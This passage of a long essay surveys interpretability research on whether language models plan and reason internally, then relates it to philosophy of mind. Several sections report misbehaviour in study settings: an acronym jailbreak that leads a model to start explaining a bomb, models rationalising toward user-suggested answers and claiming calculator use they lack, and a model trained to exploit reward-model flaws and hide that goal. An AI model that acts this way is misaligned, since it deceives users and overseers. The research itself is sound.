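The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depend on filler at the end of the prompts, the numbers from 1 to 300, which gave the models more tokens to process before answering. Without it, Gemini scored 46% on two-step questions and Opus 4 scored 17%. The filler contains no information about the question, so the improvement must come from the extra computation. Unlike Biran and colleagues' method, the filler doesn't in effect add layers, so running out of layers is probably not the only limit on these models.

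In a variant of the test, the prompt included tables of the facts needed for each step. When the prompt repeated the problem and tables, Opus 4.5 answered every two- and three-step question correctly. The model therefore seems to have more difficulty recalling facts and combining them than following a chain of references it can see.

Smaller models struggle with two-step reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on finding someone's birth year through another person born in the same year. Most did little better than guessing, although they were nearly perfect on one-step questions. The two-step ability began to appear only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt included an extra 500 tokens of other text.

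These tests measure only answers. A correct answer to a question nobody has asked before is good evidence against a memorised link, but it doesn't show which concepts the model used to reach that answer.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

The most extensive evidence about the steps themselves comes from a paper that Anthropic published in July 2026. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a way to list the concepts in a model's activity without choosing them in advance, as a probe requires. They call it the Jacobian lens. It shows which words would become more likely, either immediately or later in the text, if the activity at a given layer were slightly stronger in some direction. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how small changes carry through to the last layer, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

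$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{p,\,t,\,t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial z_{t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activity after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $z_{t'}$ is the activity after the last layer at the same position or a later one. The mean covers all such pairs in every prompt $p$. Multiplying a model's activity by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that produces word scores, gives a ranked list of words. Averaging picks out concepts that the model could generally put into words, whether or not it is about to do so in this text.

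The method also gives every word in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each one's direction is present in the model's activity, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest unchanged.

They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lists for the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the swap on 50 two-step prompts, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

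Memorised links can't easily explain the successes. The model may have relied on such links in the failures, but the failures may also come from the lens, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as approximate and incomplete. For example, it has directions only for concepts that are a single token in the model's vocabulary, and many concepts need several.

The direction for "spider" might also contain a little of "8", because the two often occur together. If so, the swap would change the answer directly and wouldn't be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared it with swapping the answers themselves, 8 for 6, at different depths in the network. If the spider swap worked through the "8" in its direction, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. But swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth,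 so the model was using "spider" before it had worked out the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the lens had found the representation the model uses, or just one of several. For each of 90 prompts, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over other prompts that imply the same concept. They then split the probe's direction into a combination of at most 25 of the lens's word directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

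Swapping the small, word-like part changed the answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens directions for the words themselves. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it in 28%. This effect was mostly indirect, since it fell to 6% when the word-like part was held at its normal value so that the remainder couldn't influence it. Most of what a probe would find in the model's activity about a spider the model never mentions has little effect on the answer unless it first changes a small part that the model could put into words.

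Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. In Sonnet 4.5, the most extensive removal reduced accuracy on the two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working than when it had to answer directly, as we would expect if written steps can replace unspoken ones.

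The paper compares these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information consciously accessible in the brain. Two of those neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, discuss the comparison in a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The results on two-step questions don't depend on this comparison.

The researchers also applied this method to rhyme planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The replacement also changed the word before the rhyme, which is another small piece of evidence for backward planning in a Claude model, from a different tool and a different couplet. The researchers made the swap at every position,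 so the result doesn't show whether the newline matters.

The last example requires more than one unspoken step. Opus 4.5 correctly answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 with 49. The lens showed 21 rising to the top of the list about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about 8% later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which each number affected the answer. A person who described the model as adding 4 and 17, doubling the result and then adding 7 would have named the right steps in order.

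### Carrying the one

The ordinary description is less accurate about how a model does addition. Most people learn at school to add 36 and 59 from the right. They add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add it to 3 and 5 to get 9. Lindsey and colleagues traced this sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two paths working in parallel.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model gets the right answer without carrying. This works as long as the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

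Lindsey and colleagues call the features that combine the two inputs "lookup table" features, since the model has in effect memorised the sums of single digits. They found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In one, a list of academic references, the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, and it matched the last digit of 9 plus 9. This is good evidence that the model computes the last digit on a separate path, at least in that text.

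Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model to add 36 and 59 and briefly explain how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for this longer prompt contained the same features as before, with some estimating the sum and others computing its last digit. The model had described a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but not the one the researchers had traced.

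Anthropic attributes the mismatch between how a model explains arithmetic and how it does it to the way models learn. A model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, which describe the method taught in schools. It learns to do arithmetic because training rewards correct answers, whatever method produces them, so the method doesn't have to match the explanation. Anthropic adds that the model gets no hints about method when it does the sum, so it develops its own strategy.

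The model may also carry the 1 somewhere the graph doesn't show, since the transcoder misses part of its activity. But the features in the graph are enough to produce the answer without a carrying step. The evidence is also limited to one explanation from one model, and a model could easily explain some other calculation accurately.

Anyone who assumes that the model is trying to add correctly, and is able to, will predict 95 regardless of how it adds. But different methods would lead to different mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, not 105. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could get either, depending on whether its estimate was too low or too high.

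## Which came first, the mental description or the mechanism

People described adding 36 and 59 as carrying a 1 long before anyone traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes the sum, and for that model the description turned out to be wrong. It could fail as a prediction only because it came first. Someone who already knows the circuit can usually find a mental word that fits it, so such a match is weak evidence that mental words predict mechanisms. It therefore matters who described language models as planning or reasoning, and who denied it, before Anthropic published the main circuits in March 2025.

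### What a forecast is worth

A small example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows why the order matters. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 25% chance that a model plans its rhymes and a 75% chance that it improvises them. When she learns something new, $E$, Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{plans} \mid E)}{P(\text{improvises} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{plans})}{P(E \mid \text{improvises})} \times \frac{P(\text{plans})}{P(\text{improvises})}$$

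The first fraction on the right compares how probable each hypothesis made the new information. The further it is from 1, the more she should change her mind.

| What she learns | Probability if the model plans | Probability if it improvises | Ratio | Her 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing a word at the newline changes the rhyme | 80% | 10% | 8 | 73% |
| The model writes good couplets | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 29% |
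| Someone who has seen the circuit finds a mental description that fits it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 26% |

The newline result changes her view a lot because the two hypotheses gave different predictions for it beforehand. Good couplets hardly change her view, since a model could write them under either hypothesis. Maar and colleagues similarly note that a writer can shape the rhythm and rhyme of the next line well enough with limited planning, and that fairly simple poetry programs had already succeeded at this.

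The last row covers mental descriptions given after the circuit is known. If the circuit had consisted of two paths meeting at the last word, an observer could still have given a mental description, such as that the model looked for a word to suit both the rhyme and the story. There are so many possible mental descriptions that one will almost always fit.

The newline result would be evidence for planning even if nobody had predicted it. But people who already know a result find it hard to judge honestly how likely it was with planning and without it. Ma and Rui found almost no effect at the newline in Llama 3.1 70B, which may still prepare its lines in some other way, yet it's easy to feel now that planning always implied such an effect. A forecast written in advance fixes both probabilities before anyone has a reason to adjust them.

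Selection can also shrink the ratio. If an improvising model had a 10% chance of showing an apparent plan on any one poem, a team that examined 20 poems would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in about half of their poems, which is too often for selection to explain well, but a single published circuit is still weaker evidence than it seems.

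### What Anthropic's team expected

Anthropic wrote of the poetry study that "we had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues say only that they initially hypothesized they would see improvisation. In an online discussion after publication, a member of the team said the researchers hadn't really doubted that models plan ahead in general, but they had several ideas about the poem, and planning wasn't obviously the best of them. Perrigo also reports that the scientists expected the model to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. His article covers the same announcement and quotes a member of the same team, so it isn't an independent record.

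All these accounts came after the result. Lindsey and colleagues didn't preregister their hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but call this a subjective judgement.

The team's recollection of being surprised deserves some caution, because a surprising finding makes a better announcement. But the two-path circuit they expected was specific enough to be proved wrong. It was also a reasonable guess, since Nainani and colleagues later found roughly that circuit in Gemma 2 2B. Researchers who expect improvisation have little reason to favour planning when they label features. The rabbit result is therefore more credible than if the team had gone looking for a plan, although nobody can know what probabilities they would have assigned beforehand.

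Some readers didn't see why the finding was surprising. One commented that models since GPT-2 had written verse that seemed impossible without preparing a rhyme at least a handful of tokens ahead. This reader may have thought so for years, but the comment came after the finding. GPT-2 is also a weak example, since Wu and colleagues had found little sign of preparation in its small version.

### Earlier forecasts on both sides

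At least one person predicted rhyme planning before the circuits for it were found. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022) describes how some tuned models concentrate on a narrow range of outputs. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, and a commenter on the post later argued that it was almost surely doing some planning, because it rhymed too well to be ending one line with any plausible word and looking for a match only at the last token of the next. The commenter doubted that anyone could settle the matter from the model's output probabilities and suggested rhyme planning as a test case for interpretability research.

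This prediction takes the intentional stance toward a model writing a poem, and it was correct for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It was vague, though, because "somewhere" could have meant the newline, the last word of the first line, or a point halfway through the second. The commenter also thought that much of ChatGPT's apparent skill came from memorised rhyming pairs, and another participant suggested that tuning might give look-ahead more weight without changing the amount of it.

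*Anticipation in LLMs*, an essay that was online by April 2024, treats the question more carefully and does not conclude that models plan. One of its examples is a GPT-3 poem about an angry turtle, which ends by rhyming "true" with "you". The word before "you" is "with", and few other rhymes for "true" could naturally follow it, so the model seems to have anticipated "you" when it wrote "with".

The essay then explains the same line without any planning. In verse, the line after one ending in "true" tends to contain words that lead to "you". A model that has learned this will favour such words one at a time, and each makes "you" more likely, even though the model never represents "you" in advance. This explanation is a strong alternative because it predicts the same text. The rhyme interventions in Haiku could test it only because they changed a word's representation while leaving the first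 line alone.

The essay's main evidence against planning came from other tasks. For example, GPT-4 couldn't unscramble "broke he saw the" into "he broke the saw". It tended to use "saw" as a verb, apparently without checking whether it could still finish the sentence. On verse, the essay concludes only that there is no clear evidence of planning, because the second rhyme of a pair usually fitted worse than the first. In a poem about a turtle, for instance, "tell" seems to be there to rhyme with "shell". A poet who chose both words together would do better. But Haiku's prompt supplied the first rhyme, "grab it", so the model had to choose only the second. GPT-3's clumsy pairs are therefore no evidence against the kind of planning that Lindsey and colleagues later found. The essay thanks Adam Jermyn, who became one of their co-authors, for comments, so at least one member of the later team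 had probably seen both hypotheses set out for rhymes.

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft denied planning more firmly in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a mostly admiring study of GPT-4 published in March 2023. They thought that producing one word at a time left the model poor at planning. When they asked for a short poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, the last line was ungrammatical. This is good evidence that the model wrote the first line without checking whether it would work backwards, but a rhyme is much easier to prepare for and far more common in the training text.

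The most general denial came from Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They argue that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own, because there is no fixed limit on how long some problems take to solve. They see a language model as closer to a vast, unreliable memory that retrieves something resembling a plan.

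Their evidence came from standard planning problems. In earlier tests by the same group, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. In newer tests, Claude 3 Opus solved 59% of 600 block-stacking problems from a description alone, but none when the researchers disguised the names of the objects and actions. The new names would not affect an ordinary planning program. These results are old, and later in 2024 members of the same group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes long working notes before it answers, solved nearly 98% of the ordinary problems and about half of the disguised ones.

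The argument from constant time doesn't rule out a planned rhyme. A model with a fixed amount of computation per token can't solve problems of unlimited size between one token and the next, but it can still keep "rabbit" available for the length of a line. Kambhampati and colleagues also use "planning" to mean something more demanding, which is assembling actions into a sequence that works even though one step may interfere with another. They complain that tasks with a single subgoal make models look like better planners than they are, and a couplet is close to such a task. The rabbit circuit doesn't refute their main claim, though it does contradict a literal reading of their title when applied to verse.

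Wu and colleagues came closest to making a conditional prediction. In April 2024, they wrote that their larger models seemed to be "planning for the future" in a way the smaller ones couldn't. The rhyme planning found in Haiku fits this. Some later results fit less well, such as the absence of the newline effect in Llama 3.1 70B and the finding by Rofin and colleagues that features useful for reading upcoming words in Gemma 2 mostly help predict the very next one.

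### Two steps, a sum and an acronym

For two-step questions, the mental description is barely a prediction, because the question itself names the steps. Yang, Biran and their colleagues had already published mixed evidence on such questions by the time Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas sentence. A well-informed reader in early 2025 would have considered both the two-step route and a memorised link plausible, and the graph contained both. The Texas features therefore gave a clearer view of what researchers already half expected. Someone reasoning only from the model's goals would have had no reason to predict the memorised link.

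For addition, Anthropic lists two guesses that someone might have made in advance. The sceptical guess is that the model memorised a huge table of sums, and the human-like guess is that it uses the longhand method people learn at school. The circuit did not fully match either guess.

Lindsey and colleagues found a more surprising mismatch when they studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The prompt asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to join the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. The model wrote "BOMB" and began to comply before it stopped. A natural inference is that it had worked out the word, understood the request and gone along with it anyway.

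The attribution graph contained no representation of the whole word before the model wrote it. Separate paths extracted the letters, and each contributed separately to the output. The model nearly always got the first three letters right, but it had about a 10% chance of garbling the ending and writing something like "BOMBO". It improvised this word, whereas in the same paper's poem example it prepared "rabbit" a line in advance. It would therefore be wrong to infer from the poem that Haiku generally knows what it is about to write.

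In another of the case studies, the mechanism came first. Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit that is active by default and leads Haiku to reply that it can't answer a question. Features for familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, switch it off. Anthropic calls this counter-intuitive and describes the model as having a "default reluctance" to speculate. "Reluctance" is a reasonable summary, but the researchers chose the word to suit a circuit they had already found, so it hardly counts as a prediction. Their test of the circuit would have been just as informative without it. They artificially activated the "known answer" features, and the model then claimed fairly consistently that an unknown person named Michael Batkin plays chess.

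### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Made-up reasoning is a clearer example of a mental description that preceded its circuit. In May 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which described models as rationalising answers that the prompt had pushed them towards. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and asked for written working. In one version, the user said they thought a particular option was correct. When that option was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models often argued for it. Across their experiments, Turpin and colleagues reviewed 426 explanations that supported a biased answer and found only one that mentioned the source of the bias.

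They inferred all this from behaviour, by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. Nearly two years later, Lindsey and colleagues traced a related case inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The problem was to multiply the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly, by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. In its written steps, the model gave the cosine as 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

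Taken alone, the 0.8 might have been a lucky guess or a rounded calculation, since the cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76. In the graph, however, features for the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5 led to a feature for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model's response moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different answer in the prompt, the model's working consistently ended at that answer.

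Two comparisons make the result more convincing. For a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed the model computing the square root of 64. It reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested, though with some second-guessing. In another cosine problem, the model wrote that it had used a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation, though their method could have missed one. So the backward path appeared where the model had both a suggested answer and a step it couldn't do.

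Turpin and colleagues had described the answer as coming before the argument, and the circuit followed that order. The circuit was also more specific than their description. A model that rationalises could invent any cosine and then get the multiplication wrong, or copy the 4 at the end. Haiku used division to find the one intermediate value that would give the suggested answer. The word "rationalising" would have covered all of these behaviours, so it correctly predicted the direction of the reasoning but not the division.

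The prediction came before the mechanism was found, but the analysis was not a hard test of it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed these prompts with a clear guess about the result, unlike an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They call the behaviour "motivated reasoning", but they didn't find the motive, because they couldn't trace why the model attended to the hint in the first place. They suggest that features for flattery or for using hints may be involved.

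### A goal that researchers trained into a model

In one experiment, Marks and colleagues knew a language model's goal because they had trained the model to have it. The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's responses during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that listed the flaws, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others too. It also learned to conceal its goal.

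If the goal-directed description is right and the model is trying to please a reward model, some representation of what reward models score highly should contribute to all these habits, including the ones it was never trained in. Separately learned habits wouldn't need a shared cause.

Lindsey and colleagues traced this model's circuits and found a feature for the flaws in reward models. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tested between a user and an assistant, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability that the model would add a verse about its poem from about 48% to 12%. Without suppression, 42% of the model's replies to a question about law schools urged the user to report crimes to the emergency number, and 56% urged the user to vote. Suppression cut these to 6% and zero. Training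 had never rewarded the extra verse or the emergency number, so these results support the description well.

When the researchers asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs. Training had apparently created a direct habit of suggesting chocolate as well as a goal of pleasing the reward model. Suppressing the reward-model features still changed the answer to "vegetables", so the goal made some difference. A wish to please the reward model explains how the habit arose, but it was only a small part of what produced this answer.

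### Sokoban and chess

The gap between a mental description and the discovery of its mechanism is longest for networks that play games. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. They trained a recurrent network, one that carries its internal activity from each step to the next, to play Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or a model of the game. They argued that it still behaved like a planner, partly because it solved more levels when it had extra rounds of computation before its first move, which should make little difference to a network that only reacts to the board.

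Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar network with 1.29 million parameters for *Planning in a Recurrent Neural Network That Plays Sokoban* (2024). They confirmed that extra computation helped and noticed that the network sometimes gained time by pacing in circles. Probes could predict its later moves from its internal activity, and changing the activity along the probes' directions changed those moves.

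A year later, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues used probes to read the network's predicted routes for the player and the boxes across each square. These routes developed as the network computed, in a way that resembled a search working forwards and backwards at once. The researchers could change what the player did by writing a different route into the network's activity. During training, the internal routes emerged at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

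This is closer to a forecast than anything in the rhyme case. Guez and colleagues had identified a behaviour that planning would explain but simple reaction would not, and other groups ran the internal tests five and six years later. However, Guez and colleagues chose a game in which planning helps and a network that could keep working on the same problem from step to step, so we can infer little from the result about how often planning arises elsewhere.

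Chess only partly fits the pattern. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program. They switched off the program's usual search through possible continuations, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. It already played well this way, but it could have done so by recognising promising patterns on the board. Jenner and colleagues treated it as an open question whether the network relied on pattern recognition or looked ahead.

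Jenner and colleagues found that a chess-playing network can look ahead. In Lindsey and colleagues' summary, the network represents good future moves, and these representations affect its current move. In positions where the network favoured a single line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Activation patching showed that activity on the squares involved in later moves was unusually important for choosing the current one. Jenner and colleagues concentrated on difficult puzzles that a weaker network failed, so their result doesn't show that the network looks ahead in every position. The network's strong play had made look-ahead worth testing, much as good couplets had for rhyme planning, but the evidence favouring look-ahead over pattern recognition came from the network's internal activity.

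## Whether the circuits vindicate talk of plans and reasoning

People credited language models with plans, and researchers later found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented a rhyme before it began a line of verse and that this representation shaped the line. The finding raises the question of whether those people were right that the model really had a plan. Philosophers had already debated a similar question about humans for decades, and they still disagree about what discoveries about the brain could show about beliefs and intentions.

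For the carrot couplet, the argument has four premises:

1. If the model is aiming at an ending for its line, some inner state represents that ending and guides the words before it.
2. Such a state exists, namely the activity for "rabbit" on the newline.
3. This state plays the role that a plan plays in a person.
4. Whatever plays that role is a plan.

It follows that Haiku planned to end its line with "rabbit". The conclusion of a similar argument about the Texas example would be that Haiku reasoned its way to "Austin". The experiments are good evidence that the inner state exists, at least in Haiku, so the dispute is mostly about the other premises.

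The evidence needed also depends on what the argument is supposed to prove. The most modest conclusion is that calling the model a planner is useful, because it gives good predictions for little effort. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's sketch of a view on which there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, although we can hardly manage without talking about them. Someone with that view could call Haiku a planner whatever its circuits looked like. A stronger conclusion is that the description tracks a real pattern that would exist even if nobody described it. The strongest is that "plan" names a discrete state inside the model that causes the line to come out as it does. Good couplets can show that the description is useful, and perhaps that the pattern exists, but a claim about inner causes needs evidence from inside the model.

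### What a goal predicts about the inside

Dennett would not accept the premise that a goal requires a matching inner state. In *True Believers*, he separates two empirical claims that he thinks people often confuse: that describing people by their beliefs and goals picks out a real pattern in their behaviour, and that a roughly matching pattern inside the brain produces it. He considers the claim about behaviour beyond serious doubt. He expects some version of the claim about the brain to prove correct, but finds the reasons for it less than overwhelming and points out that doubting it doesn't mean doubting the pattern in behaviour.

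Smith and colleagues consider a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. Such a program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent who notices this can use it to predict the program's play. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because each one emerges separately from the search. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite this way, but the example shows that a description can predict a system well without corresponding to any part of it.

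Dennett's essay *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* proposes connecting everyday talk of belief to physiology in two stages, according to the summary in Hoffman's *A Reading of Daniel C. Dennet's Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology* (2003). The first stage turns everyday talk into "intentional system theory", an abstract account of what a rational system would believe and do. The second, "sub-personal cognitive psychology", studies the machinery that makes a physical system behave that way. On this view, tracing a circuit belongs to the second stage. Finding that a model improvises its rhymes would change our view of the machinery but not the abstract account, provided that the model still rhymed.

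Dennett still thinks the inside matters. We can describe a thermostat as believing that the room is too cold, but the same device could control the water level in a tank, so there is little reason to say that its state is about temperature. If we give it eyes, some knowledge of geography and a choice of fuel suppliers, it needs a far more complicated interior, and very few other interpretations will fit. Dennett concludes that if we can predict a system across many situations by attributing beliefs to it, its internal organisation must be severely constrained. This constraint is general, so it gives us reason to expect a rich internal organisation in a model that writes good verse on any subject, but no reason to expect a specific state, such as one for "rabbit" on the newline.

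Whether the first premise is true depends on what the person describing the model meant. Someone who says the model is trying to rhyme predicts only how the line will end, while someone who says it has already picked its word makes a riskier claim about the order of events inside it. The person who argued that ChatGPT couldn't be looking for its rhyme only at the last token made the second kind of claim. For that kind, the premise is true almost by definition, and the experiments at the newline are a fair test of the claim.

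### Rhyming as a real pattern

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of the data points, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a grid of 900 black and white dots that form five dark bars, with some random dots added. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, and it is usually shorter to describe the bars and then list the exceptions. With enough random dots, that description is no longer shorter than the full list, and the pattern disappears.

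The same test works for couplets. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 1,024 words could end a line and 16 of them rhyme with the line before. Naming the last word outright takes 10 bits. Someone who expects rhymes can first signal whether the line rhymes and then pick the word from the appropriate list. If a share $r$ of the lines rhyme, the average cost per line is

$$L(r) = H(r) + r\log_2 16 + (1-r)\log_2 1008$$

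where $H(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$ is the cost of the signal. At the 60% rhyming rate that Hanna and Ameisen measured for Qwen-3 14B, this comes to 7.4 bits. At the 28% that Gemma 2 2B managed in Jacopin's patching test, it is 9.2 bits, which is still a saving. A model that ended its lines at random would cost the full 10 bits. By this standard even a poor rhymer shows a real pattern.

However, an improviser could also produce this rhyming pattern. If a model plans, the middle of a line should also help an observer guess its ending, even when the first line is hidden. Maar and colleagues found this in all 23 of their models, though preparing the ending late in the line could also produce it.

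Dennett also argues that such patterns would be real even for an observer who didn't need them. In *True Believers*, he imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour from physics alone. They can predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But if they don't see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order, they have missed something objective. A researcher who knew every circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Qwen-3 would be in a similar position. The two models carry the rhyme to the end of the line in different ways, and describing both as trying to rhyme is the easiest way to see what they have in common.

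Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that this notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate, and that Dennett avoids discussing exactly how mental descriptions relate to the physical levels beneath them. The couplets give the objection some support. "Rabbit" in Haiku and "habit" in Gemma 2 2B both rhyme with "grab it", but the evidence suggests that only Haiku computed its candidate rhymes before the line began, a difference that usually matters to people who talk about planning.

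Dennett could reply that planners and improvisers do behave differently once researchers alter the model's internal state at the newline, so the difference is still a pattern in behaviour. That is true, but the pattern appears only after this intervention, which requires researchers to attend to the mechanism. The main attraction of the intentional stance was that it let observers ignore the mechanism.

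### Fodor's inner causes and Block's lookup table

Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs and desires had to be inner causes. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett ranks five views by how real they take beliefs to be, from Fodor's "industrial-strength" realism to Paul Churchland's denial that beliefs exist. Dennett puts his own "mild realism" in the middle. Stich draws the same contrast between Fodor and Dennett in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*. He counts Dennett as a sort of realist and Fodor as a Realist with a capital R, someone who holds that the inner states that cause behaviour divide up roughly as everyday psychology divides them.

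Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought, a code in the brain with its own words and grammar. Each belief would correspond to a sentence in this code, and each step of an inference to a physical process that turns some sentences into others. If he is right, having a goal requires a matching inner state, and tracing circuits is the proper way to check whether the model has that state.

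The Dallas question fits this picture better than the couplet does. The circuit that produces "Austin" has separate parts for the place and for the request for a capital, and replacing Texas with California in the circuit gives "Sacramento", as if the model were applying the same operation to a different state. Merely associating Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin wouldn't require a separate part for "capital". But the features represent Texas, not the sentence "Dallas is in Texas". The connection between the city and its state is in the network's weights, and nobody has shown that it has the structure of a sentence.

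Ned Block argued that internals matter for a different reason. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he described a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a certain length. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. The machine would seem intelligent to anyone who talked to it, but Block thought it had no intelligence of its own, because the people who wrote the conversations had done all the thinking. If he is right, predicting a system's behavior well by attributing goals to it isn't enough to show that it has goals.

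A table of couplets would be a small version of Block's machine. It could pair "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and an observer who treated the table as a poet would correctly predict a good rhyme. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. Even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense as a line of verse, the table would need about $10^{23}$ entries, far more than a network with a trillion parameters could store. Smith and colleagues note that storing every output of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, would take many more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

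Dennett's argument about inner complexity therefore explains why a complete lookup table is not a serious alternative explanation for new lines of verse. But Smith and colleagues add that a system could be partly like Block's machine, and language models are partly like it. Haiku's direct link from Dallas to Austin resembles a table entry, and Claude Opus 4.6 may have already known the carrot couplet. Nobody could detect either from the answer alone.

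Block's objection is also much easier to meet than Fodor's standard. It requires only that the model compute its answers in some suitable way instead of retrieving them. It does not require inner sentences or a separate part for each belief. The experiments on "rabbit" and "Texas" are good evidence that Haiku computes its answers in such a way.

### Discrete, interpretable and causally active

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon turned the demand for inner causes into three conditions. They argued that everyday psychology assumes beliefs are functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose them one at a time), semantically interpretable (they have contents we can state) and causes of behaviour. In one of their examples, Alice has two reasons to go to her office, to send some email and to talk to her research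 assistant. We assume there can be a fact about which reason made her go. Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought there could be no such fact for some neural networks, because these networks store all their information across the same connections. They concluded that if human memory works like that, there are no beliefs.

Of the conditions, "rabbit" most clearly meets the causal one, since changing it changes the line. It also does well on discreteness, because researchers could suppress it and get a line ending in "habit", much as Alice might still go to the office to see her assistant if her email could wait. The Dallas question resembles Alice's case even more closely, because a route through Texas and a direct link both favour the same answer. It makes sense to ask how much each contributed, although the published swaps don't settle it.

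Some of this discreteness comes from the method, since a transcoder's training favours a few separate features. In the model itself, a direction in its activity is discrete, not a component. This seems good enough, because Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked for states that can come and go separately, not for separate pieces of hardware. In the open models, by contrast, researchers have mostly found a representation of the rhyme sound at the end of the first line, and much weaker evidence that the models represent a particular word.

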